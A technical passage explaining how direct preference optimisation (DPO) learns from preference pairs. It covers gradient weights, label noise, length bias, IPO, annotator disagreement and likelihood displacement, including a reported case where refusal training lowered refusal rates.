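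The count describes only the first update, which pushes the policy towards every feature correlated with winning. Later updates can separate the features if some pairs have one feature in the winning response and the other in the losing response. If the programming example also included pairs in which a wrong function has a comment and a correct one does not, those pairs would push the policy away from comments and towards correctness. Once correctness accounts for the labels, the margins grow, the weights shrink, and little push towards comments remains. If comments and correctness coincide in every pair, later updates cannot separate them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the general point for log-linear policies that DPO can reduce its loss through any feature that predicts the winner, including one whose link with quality disappears outside the training data.

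Corrections for noise and for bias act on different parts of the gradient. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes a known flip rate, e, and adds e/(1 − 2e) to every weight. At a flip rate of 10%, this raises the initial weight from 0.5 to 0.625 and restores the expected first update to its full size. The paper shows that, for log-linear policies, the corrected method still needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same guarantee, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. The correction also restores the push towards length, from 800 units back to 1,000.

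Ferrara and colleagues instead adjust each pair's weight according to a named attribute, such as length. Suppose annotators favour longer responses by 1 in log-odds for reasons unrelated to quality, so that the longer response wins 73% of the time. The loss initially gives a pair a weight of 0.27 if the longer response won and 0.73 if it lost. The pushes towards and away from length are then both 0.73 × 0.27, so they cancel.

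This works only if someone decides that the attribute is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons can show how annotators' biases differ, but not how much bias they all share, because shared bias looks the same as real quality in the labels.

### Where the updates stop

Suppose that many annotators judge one pair, and a share p of them choose response 1. Averaging the steps over their labels replaces the label in the formula with p:

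average step = learning rate × β × ( p − σ(m) ) × d

At p = 0.73, the factor in brackets is 0.23 at the start, 0.11 when the margin reaches 0.5, and 0 when it reaches 1. Individual labels still contribute to the gradient at a margin of 1, but their contributions cancel because, of every 100 labels, the 73 in favour have a weight of 0.27 each and the 27 against have a weight of 0.73 each. If the margin rises further, the minority's labels outweigh the majority's and lower it again. Training on a single pair therefore settles at σ(m) = p, the exact optimum derived from the loss.

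Kim and colleagues extend this to a response that is compared with several others. Leaving aside the influence of other responses, its implicit reward changes in proportion to the gap between its observed win rate and the win rate that the current implicit rewards predict, and stops changing when the two rates match.

Random label flips can stop the margin from growing forever. If everyone prefers response 1 but a fraction e of the labels flip, p is 1 − e and the margin settles at ln((1 − e)/e), or about 2.2 for one flip in ten. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive this result in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* and describe the noise as an implicit form of regularisation because it limits the margin in this way. With one label in ten flipped, once the margin reaches 2, the flipped labels together push it down about 80% as hard as the other labels push it up.

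When a pair has a single label, the bracket is 1 − σ(m), which is positive at every finite margin. The pair therefore keeps pushing the margin up, though more weakly as the margin grows. The same is true when a thousand annotators judge a pair unanimously. In an idealised setting with two responses and very small steps, Xu and colleagues show that the margin eventually grows with the logarithm of training time. Each doubling of training time then adds about 0.7 to the margin, and reaching a margin of 10 takes roughly 150 times as long as reaching 5. How large the margin gets depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, not on any frequency in the labels.

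Most datasets have one label per pair, but one network learns from all the pairs. If the shorter response wins in 73 of 100 similar pairs, a general preference for brevity can settle much as it would if all 100 labels were for one pair. A large network may also learn the 27 exceptions one by one, and then they no longer limit the general preference. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane prove that pairs the model has learned well contribute exponentially little to the gradient, so late in training the gradient comes mostly from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just correctly, including exceptions and mislabelled pairs. When the gradients from these pairs conflict with those from the well-learned pairs, the well-learned pairs' margins can shrink again.

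### How length and formatting enter the update

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is also a sum, with one term per token. *SimPO* concludes that long responses therefore receive larger updates in DPO and can dominate training. Tripling a response's length triples the size of this sum if the terms all point the same way, but increases it by a factor of only about 1.7 if they are unrelated.

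This favours long responses only if the labels lean towards length, because a long rejected response also receives a larger push downwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the gradient encourages verbosity when chosen responses are systematically longer. The sum over tokens suggests that this happens because training makes continuing more probable at each point where the long chosen response could have stopped, and makes stopping less probable at the point where the short rejected response ended.

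Formatting can affect the gradient in the same way. A list of ten items contains ten bullet markers, and each adds its own term to the sum. If those terms point in similar directions, one chosen list pushes the policy towards bullet points about ten times, whereas a decisive fact may occupy only a few tokens.

Length also affects the weights. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02. A 300-token chosen response then has a log-ratio of 6, and a 100-token rejected response has a log-ratio of 2. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.4 and the weight is 0.40. If the longer response were the rejected one, the margin would be −0.4 and the weight would be 0.60.

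*Limite 1B* avoids this effect by defining the implicit reward with the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum, which makes both margins 0. It uses a beta of 5. In a 50-token response, this gives each token the same coefficient as a beta of 0.1 would with the sum. In a 500-token response, each token gets a tenth of that. Averaging removes the arithmetical advantage of having more tokens, but it doesn't change the labels. If longer responses win most comparisons, most pairs still favour continuing at the point where the shorter response stops.

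Averaging can also make a model worse. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) modifies DPO so that some tokens count more than others, and reports that adding length normalisation to this method significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper's explanation is that dividing by length has much the same effect as lowering beta. LLM judges score both benchmarks, and a bias towards long answers could also have contributed to the drop.

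## When the theoretical equivalence fails

Margins match the log-odds of the labels only if the policy can express the annotators' reward, no preference is unanimous, the comparisons cover the responses, and the annotators share one reward. Ordinary training breaks all four conditions, and each failure has different consequences.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

When a network cannot express the annotators' reward, DPO settles for the closest one it can express, which Gopalan and colleagues define as the one that minimises

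sum over pairs of: number of comparisons × KL( true label frequencies ‖ predicted label frequencies )

The closest reward can still rank the responses wrongly. In Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

probabilities of A, B and C = ( e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 ) / ( e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1 )

θ starts at 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ multiplies A's weight by some factor and divides B's by the same factor, so the policy can raise either A or B relative to C, but not both. The labels are unlimited in number and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. B beats A 73% of the time, A beats C 73%, and B beats C 88%.

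Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO raises θ until A's implicit reward is 1 above C's, which fits the labels on that pair. The same change puts B's implicit reward 1 below C's, so the implicit reward predicts that A beats B 88% of the time, although annotators choose B in 73% of cases. With a beta of 1, the policy changes as follows. The last column shows the best that RLHF could do with the same one-parameter policy and the true reward.

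| Response | True reward | At the start | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even though the labels were perfect. The imbalance need not be extreme. If the other two pairs are equally common, A overtakes B once the A–C pair is about 3.6 times as common as each of them. When all three pairs are equally common, DPO does raise B, but it ranks A below C.

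Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives every response in the training data an adjustable number, or offset. The loss adds the chosen response's offset minus the rejected one's to the margin. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and they are not part of the finished model. Without a constraint, they could account for all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore pushes them towards values that would not affect RLHF. Near the reference policy, rewards affect RLHF only through the average of reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability, so the penalty pushes the same average, with offsets in place of rewards, towards zero.

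In the example, this condition requires A and B to have equal offsets. Offsets of 2.5 for A and B and 1 for C leave the implicit reward to supply −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The policy can express those values, which rank B highest. The proof that AuxDPO finds the RLHF solution holds only for large beta, when the policy stays near the reference. At a beta of 1, AuxDPO would raise B's probability to 0.51, short of RLHF's 0.66.

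A one-parameter policy proves that the failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens in a network with billions of parameters. Experiments by Gopalan and colleagues give some indirect evidence. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-written feedback, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO, though DPO lowered its scores in law and history. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. On two smaller models, AuxDPO also did markedly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable, which fits the theory that limited expressiveness is the problem. But an offset could equally absorb a wrong label, so the gains do not show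 that limited expressiveness caused DPO's lower scores.

A policy with limited expressiveness distorts the patterns in the preference labels. It learns patterns that it can express and that occur in many pairs, at the expense of rarer ones that require opposing parameter updates. Cleaner labels would not fix this, but a different mix of comparisons might.

### Responses that always win

Beta normally limits how far a preference can move the policy from the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this limit disappears when the preference is unanimous. If A always beats B, the exact margin is infinite, and dividing it by beta leaves it infinite. The policy must therefore give B zero probability, however large beta is.

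Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds in the objective with the plain probability of winning. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty, here weighted by a setting called τ, always keeps some hold. For one preference pair the IPO loss is

( ln[ π(chosen) / π(rejected) ] − ln[ πref(chosen) / πref(rejected) ] − 1/(2τ) )²

The loss is zero when training has moved the log-odds between the two responses by exactly 1/(2τ), and it rises again if they move further. If a share p of the labels favours one response, the opposing targets average out to a movement of (p − ½)/τ. Starting from a reference policy that writes two responses equally often, the two methods lead to these probabilities for the favoured response:

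| Share of labels | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The argument depends mainly on the jump at the bottom of the third column. At a beta of 10, the policy's probability for the preferred response is 0.61 when one label in a hundred favours the other response, and rises to 1 when none do.

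To test this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses, using three labels in which the first response beat both others and the second beat the third. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on always producing the first response at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. When the penalty was strong, IPO stayed close to the starting policy, which gave the three responses equal probability. The reverse problem, in which the probability of a response that never wins falls to zero, is probably more common in real data, because most responses in a preference dataset appear only once or twice.

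Standard RLHF should have the same flaw, since a reward model fitted to unanimous labels should also produce infinite scores. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits the labels, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that DPO lost this protection by dropping the separate reward model. They acknowledge that stopping DPO training early restores some of it.

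*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can fail to reverse a strong preference for the rejected response, because it aims to shift the reference policy's odds by only a fixed factor. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20 to 1 and τ is 0.5, a perfect IPO fit still leaves that response ahead by more than 7 to 1. IPO also controls the ratio between the two responses but not the probability of either, so both probabilities can rise or fall together, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. The original IPO paper tested the method only on toy problems. In Gopalan and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1-8B, IPO scored 31.7% on MMLU-Pro against DPO's 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback, but the two were nearly level after training on MMLU-Pro itself.

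Here DPO exaggerates what the labels contain. A pair with only one label counts as unanimous, so DPO pushes the policy towards certainty even when the annotator found the choice nearly even, just as it would for a clear-cut choice. IPO limits this push but does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for a preference. If longer responses win 73% of comparisons for no good reason, IPO still raises the odds of longer responses, by a bounded amount.

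### Responses outside the comparisons

Like DPO, IPO fixes only the probability ratios between compared responses, so its bounded target does not determine the probabilities of responses that nobody compared.

*The Importance of Online Data* shows that a small error in DPO's implicit rewards can shift much of the policy's probability to a response the labels don't cover. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy only ever writes the first two. DPO learns implicit rewards for those two that are each 0.05 too low, so the difference between them is exactly right. At a beta of 0.1, though, the error multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and the remaining 39% goes to the third response, about which the labels contain no information. Since the reference policy never writes that response, the KL divergence is infinite. A real language model gives every text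 some tiny probability, so in practice the divergence would be very large rather than infinite.

The paper's general result compares how far each method can fall short of the best policy in the worst case. For DPO, this shortfall grows with the largest factor by which any available policy could raise a response's probability above its reference value, which can be extremely large for text. For RLHF, only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference matter, because the penalty on the policy's own responses rules out the rest. The RLHF guarantee requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which developers usually ensure by clipping or rescaling them.

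*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two methods' sets of solutions. Every policy that is optimal for RLHF with a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for RLHF, including ones that favour unseen responses. The paper attributes this problem to narrow preference data. RLHF is less vulnerable, but such data can also lead its reward model to overrate unfamiliar text.

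These results show which policies DPO permits, but Gopalan and colleagues object that training might never reach the bad policy in the three-response example. They also note that good coverage is not enough, since the reference policy in their own counterexample gives each response a probability of one third. The two papers are compatible because the guarantee for DPO under full coverage assumes a nearly accurate implicit reward, which a one-parameter policy cannot achieve.

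Some evidence suggests that the drift matters in practice. *The Importance of Online Data* introduces hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled responses that the policy generates during training. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. PPO still had higher win rates.

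When the labels don't determine a response's probability, it depends on how the network generalises. *The Importance of Online Data* illustrates this with a log-linear policy in which one response lies halfway between two others. Suppose the three responses are short, medium and long, all equally likely at first, and annotators compare only the short and medium ones, choosing the medium one 73% of the time. Fitting this preference also puts the long response's implicit reward 1 above the medium one's. At a beta of 1, the long response's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.67, while the medium one's falls to 0.24, even though annotators usually chose the medium response.

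This extrapolation helps if longer answers really are better, because the model then produces a good response that the dataset lacked. The paper presents this as a reason why DPO can work even while chosen responses become less probable. But if annotators only liked a little more detail, the model now writes at a length that nobody endorsed. The implicit reward agrees with the label on every compared pair in both cases, so checking it against the training labels would not show which one has occurred.

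### Annotators who disagree

Suppose that 60% of annotators always choose A and 40% always choose B. Each person's preference is absolute, but the pooled log-odds are only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At a beta of 0.1, a policy that starts with an even split ends up producing A 98% of the time. Pooling the labels loses the strength of each group's preference, and the small beta exaggerates the difference in size between the groups.

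When the labels for a pair of responses split 50/50, DPO in the ideal case leaves the reference policy's odds between them unchanged. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note this for responses of equal quality. DPO therefore gives the same result whether half the population strongly favours each response or nobody has a preference.

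The strength of preferences is also lost when they are not absolute. If 60% of annotators give A a reward 2 higher than B, and 40% give B a reward 5 higher than A, B leads by 0.8 on average. Yet A wins 53% of comparisons in the pooled labels, because a vote counts the same however strongly the annotator feels, and at a beta of 0.1 the policy writes A 78% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous pairs, as DPO does, can reliably estimate how much annotators' rewards vary. It also argues that the average reward is the best target for a single policy, and developers need information about the annotators to find it.

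Recovering the groups from the labels would help, but Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that pairwise labels are not enough if each annotator supplies only one, even with infinitely many annotators. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and that annotators differ in their weights. If half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50/50. The split would be the same if everyone's weights were doubled or set to zero.

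Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses removes the ambiguity. Suppose the responses differ only in formality, with values of −1, 0 and 1, and that half the annotators weight formality by 3 and half by −3. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all annotators were indifferent. When annotators see all three responses at once, each group mostly picks its preferred extreme, and only about 5% of annotators choose the middle response, whereas indifferent annotators would choose it a third of the time. The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires that the responses vary enough in their features, that extreme weights are rare enough, and that the responses shown to annotators do not depend on their tastes. Collecting many varied pairs from each person would also suffice, but the number needed grows with the number of features, so this is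 impractical for realistic reward models.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds the same gap between choices from two options and choices from three outside the Bradley-Terry model. When the values that annotators place on responses follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise choices cannot reveal how those values are correlated.

Chidambaram and colleagues also built a method, EM-DPO, that alternates between estimating which type each annotator belongs to and training a separate policy for each type. They tested it on simulated users choosing phrases that suited their personalities. Two personality types, each 30% of users, were exact opposites, and a third made up the remaining 40%. Each user made one choice. The figures below show how often the best available policy for each type ranked its choices correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

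| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| DPO with known types and more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Ordinary DPO learned the third type's preferences and almost nothing about the other 60% of users, whose labels cancelled out. Comparing three options helped, but most of the gap to the results with known types remained, so a practical method may fail to recover groups even when they are provably recoverable. On simulated opinion-poll answers from four countries, with 32 questions per user, EM-DPO ranked answers about as accurately as a single DPO policy.

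A 60/40 split in favour of A can come from two groups with lasting, opposing preferences. It can also come from 20% of annotators always choosing A while the other 80% have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers repeating questions and letting annotators abstain as ways to distinguish lasting differences from forced choices. If the question were repeated, the random choosers would often change their answers, while annotators with lasting preferences would give the same ones.

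## Measurements of what trained models learn from their pairs

An ordinary training run stops well short of the exact optimum, and a network cannot set each response's probability separately, so only measurement can show how much a trained model has learned from its labels. The result depends on whether researchers measure the implicit reward or the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

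### Ranking accuracy

Suppose the reference policy gives a chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training moves these to −115 and −105. At a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 1. But the policy still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. The pair therefore counts as correct in the model's implicit-reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin, but as incorrect in its ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability.

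*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured ranking accuracy in open models of the time, some tuned with DPO and some with RLHF. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. For AlpacaFarm, a dataset with known shares of raters behind each label, the paper also calculated what the exact optimum would have scored. The ideal figures below are medians over a range of betas:

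| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Scores below 50% partly reflect length, since chosen responses are usually longer and therefore less probable. Correcting for length brings the models to 53% or 54%, barely better than guessing. The ideal score is probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as a near-certain preference, and a few raters can easily agree by chance.

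The paper examines how the low scores arise by training three models with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the run on Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew. Yet when the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs already in the right order.

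A short theorem explains why a badly wrong order is hard to reverse. Let c be the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. The margin is then

margin = β × ( policy's log-odds in favour of the chosen response + c )

The policy ranks the pair correctly once its log-odds for the chosen response reach 0, which happens when the margin reaches βc and the loss on the pair falls to −ln σ(βc). With a beta of 0.1, the requirements are:

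| Reference odds for the rejected response | c | Loss at which the order flips | Label share that gives this margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 57% |
| 22,000 to 1 | 10 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 485 million to 1 | 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Training starts at a loss of 0.69, so the first pair flips early and the last one hardly ever flips. Odds like those in the last row are not unusual, since fifty extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1 are enough to produce them. The last column gives the label share at which the exact optimum would flip the order. Below that share, the reference policy's odds outweigh the labels even after a perfect fit, so some of the low ranking accuracy is an intended effect of the KL penalty rather than a failure to learn.

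The theorem holds for any policy, but the measurements come from 2024 and from models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are no guide to the accuracy of current models. The paper also does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy at first rose together with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still falling.

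### Likelihood displacement

One way this can happen is through the probability that a pair leaves unaccounted for. Take a prompt to which the reference policy gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 0.4 each, with 0.2 left for everything else. Training lowers the chosen response to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.01. At a beta of 0.1:

| | Before | After | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
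| Chosen response | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Rejected response | 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| All other responses | 0.20 | 0.79 | – |

The margin has grown from 0 to 0.30 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, but 79% of the time the model now writes a response that nobody labelled. Probabilities of about 0.762 for the preferred response and 0.038 for the rejected one would have given the same loss, because their ratio is also 20 to 1, and would have left the other responses with a combined probability of 0.20.

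In real training runs, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, with the rejected ones falling further. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Over 1,000 passes through the data, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308 and that of the rejected ones from −259 to −437. That is far more passes than are used in practice, but the chosen responses had already fallen to −281 after 100 passes.

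Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement and reduced it to a nearly minimal case. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, gave each model one pass of SFT on the chosen answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

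| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
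| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to a variant of the preferred token, meaning a separate token that differs only in a capital letter or a leading space. When the two responses mean nearly the same thing, much of the displaced probability can move to their opposite. Earlier work attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the SFT stage. Response length and dataset size cannot explain it when the model trains on a single pair of one-token responses, and it also occurred without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO.

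This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. At each position the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and each token's score is the product of the hidden state and that token's own vector. Training on one pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, as a drastic simplification, that each vector is a single number for negativity, which is −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 1.5 for Never. Preferring No to Never then moves the hidden state by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, towards less negativity. The score of Yes rises by 0.5, while the scores of No and Never fall by 0.5 and 0.75. No therefore gains 0.25 on Never, which matches the label, but Yes gains 1 on No, four times as much.

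### When the chosen response falls

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition for responses of any length. Write g₊ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g₋ for that of the rejected one's. After one small step on the pair, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

chosen: |g₊|² − g₊ · g₋

rejected: g₊ · g₋ − |g₋|²

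If g₊ is (1, 0) and g₋ is (2, 1), the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one's by 2 − 5 = −3, so both fall and the margin grows. For both to fall, the rejected response's gradient must be longer than the chosen one's as well as similar to it, since two identical gradients would cancel. Gradients tend to lengthen as a response becomes less probable, which would explain why the chosen response's probability first rose and then fell in a run on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

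In the one-pair experiment of Kim and colleagues, the chosen response became more probable, which seems to conflict with the single-token results of Razin and colleagues. The amount of training may partly explain the difference. Kim and colleagues took one step, whereas Razin and colleagues continued training and recorded the lowest probability the chosen response reached. When Kim and colleagues took a step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less probable, and they attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts.

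Gradients are expensive to compare across a dataset. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score of the same shape from hidden states, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). With H₊ and H₋ for the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

They scored every pair in UltraFeedback, formed subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score and trained on each subset separately. In every model, the chosen responses' probability fell more as the score increased, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because a longer rejected response adds more terms to H₋.

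Jian and colleagues argue that much of the lost probability goes to the response that was already most likely. They asked the Qwen model for 11 × 12, used five correct answers as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected, and kept the model's single most probable answer out of the data. The correct answers gained probability and the wrong ones lost it, as intended, but the excluded answer also gained, although it was never labelled as preferred. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several reports of DPO doing harm in mathematics and reasoning. Few responses in these areas are correct, so probability that leaves a correct one is likely to go to a wrong one.

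### Training to refuse that produced compliance

The most serious result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from safety training, in which Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a small reward model chose between two responses of the same kind.

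DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. No label favoured compliance over refusal, and the training had no competing helpfulness objective. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, much like the pair "No" and "Never", and training on these pairs moved probability away from refusals in general.

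Nothing in the labels explains this outcome. The loss fell, so the margins were moving in the direction the labels specified, but the model's behaviour moved in the opposite direction. An auditor who checked the data only for unwanted preferences would have found nothing wrong.

Pairs with two refusals and pairs with two non-refusals each lowered refusal rates when the researchers trained on them alone. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting point, as did keeping up to 15%. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for making chosen responses more probable, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues point to the many successful uses of DPO for general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often harmless there.

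### Later work on causes and remedies

Pairs of similar responses are common in the preference data used in practice. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the chosen response says that "Dan, the protagonist," got a coke out of the cooler, while the rejected one leaves out "the protagonist". On their SFT version of Llama 3-8B, the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities had a positive inner product in 71.4% of test pairs. Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number slightly below 1. They prove that, when the inner product is positive, each step leaves the chosen response more probable than a plain DPO step would, but usually with a smaller margin over the rejected response.

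Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. Let t be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. The penalty is the sum of t ln t over all responses, weighted by their reference probabilities. They show that the DPO loss can also be derived from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the labelled responses. Since t ln t is lowest at t = 1/e, the policy that maximises this objective gives every labelled response at most 37% of its reference probability, provided some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward. This proves that the DPO loss permits displacement, but it doesn't prove that training must produce it.

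An experiment in the SquaredPO paper suggests that displacement rarely reverses once it begins. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in every later pass. DPO's win rate against the untrained model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO replaces t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. Its win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it protected the model well against damage, but the model gained little from its labels.

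*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) suggests why displacement can be severe without ruining a model's text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response had typically lost about 10. One such token makes the exact response about 22,000 times less probable but leaves nearly all of its wording as likely as before, so the model can still produce close variants of the chosen response. Im and colleagues add a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two responses, after correcting for length. They report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark with an LLM judge, and over 9% on general benchmarks.

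Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several remedies on one small model, Pythia-410M, trained on HH-RLHF. The figures are changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model:

| Method | Chosen responses | Gap between chosen and rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | +14.5 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.2 | +8.9 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | +14.8 | −25.1 |
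| IPO | −1.0 | +8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | +7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | +8.5 | −1.4 |

Under plain DPO, the model's own most likely output gained 5.9, which fits the account by Jian and colleagues. Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets. Gate-DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi propose, stops lowering a rejected response's probability once the response is improbable. With their settings, a response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.3 keeps its full weight in the margin, and one at 0.05 keeps about 8%. The methods that protect the chosen responses have smaller margins than DPO, so a large margin on its own is poor evidence of healthy training.

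Adding an SFT term is the simplest remedy. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed within about 0.07 of zero with such a term, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. As a side effect, the SFT term trains the model to imitate the whole chosen response, including habits of phrasing that the rejected response shares and that no annotator expressed a view on. DPO's own update cancels any feature that the two responses share.

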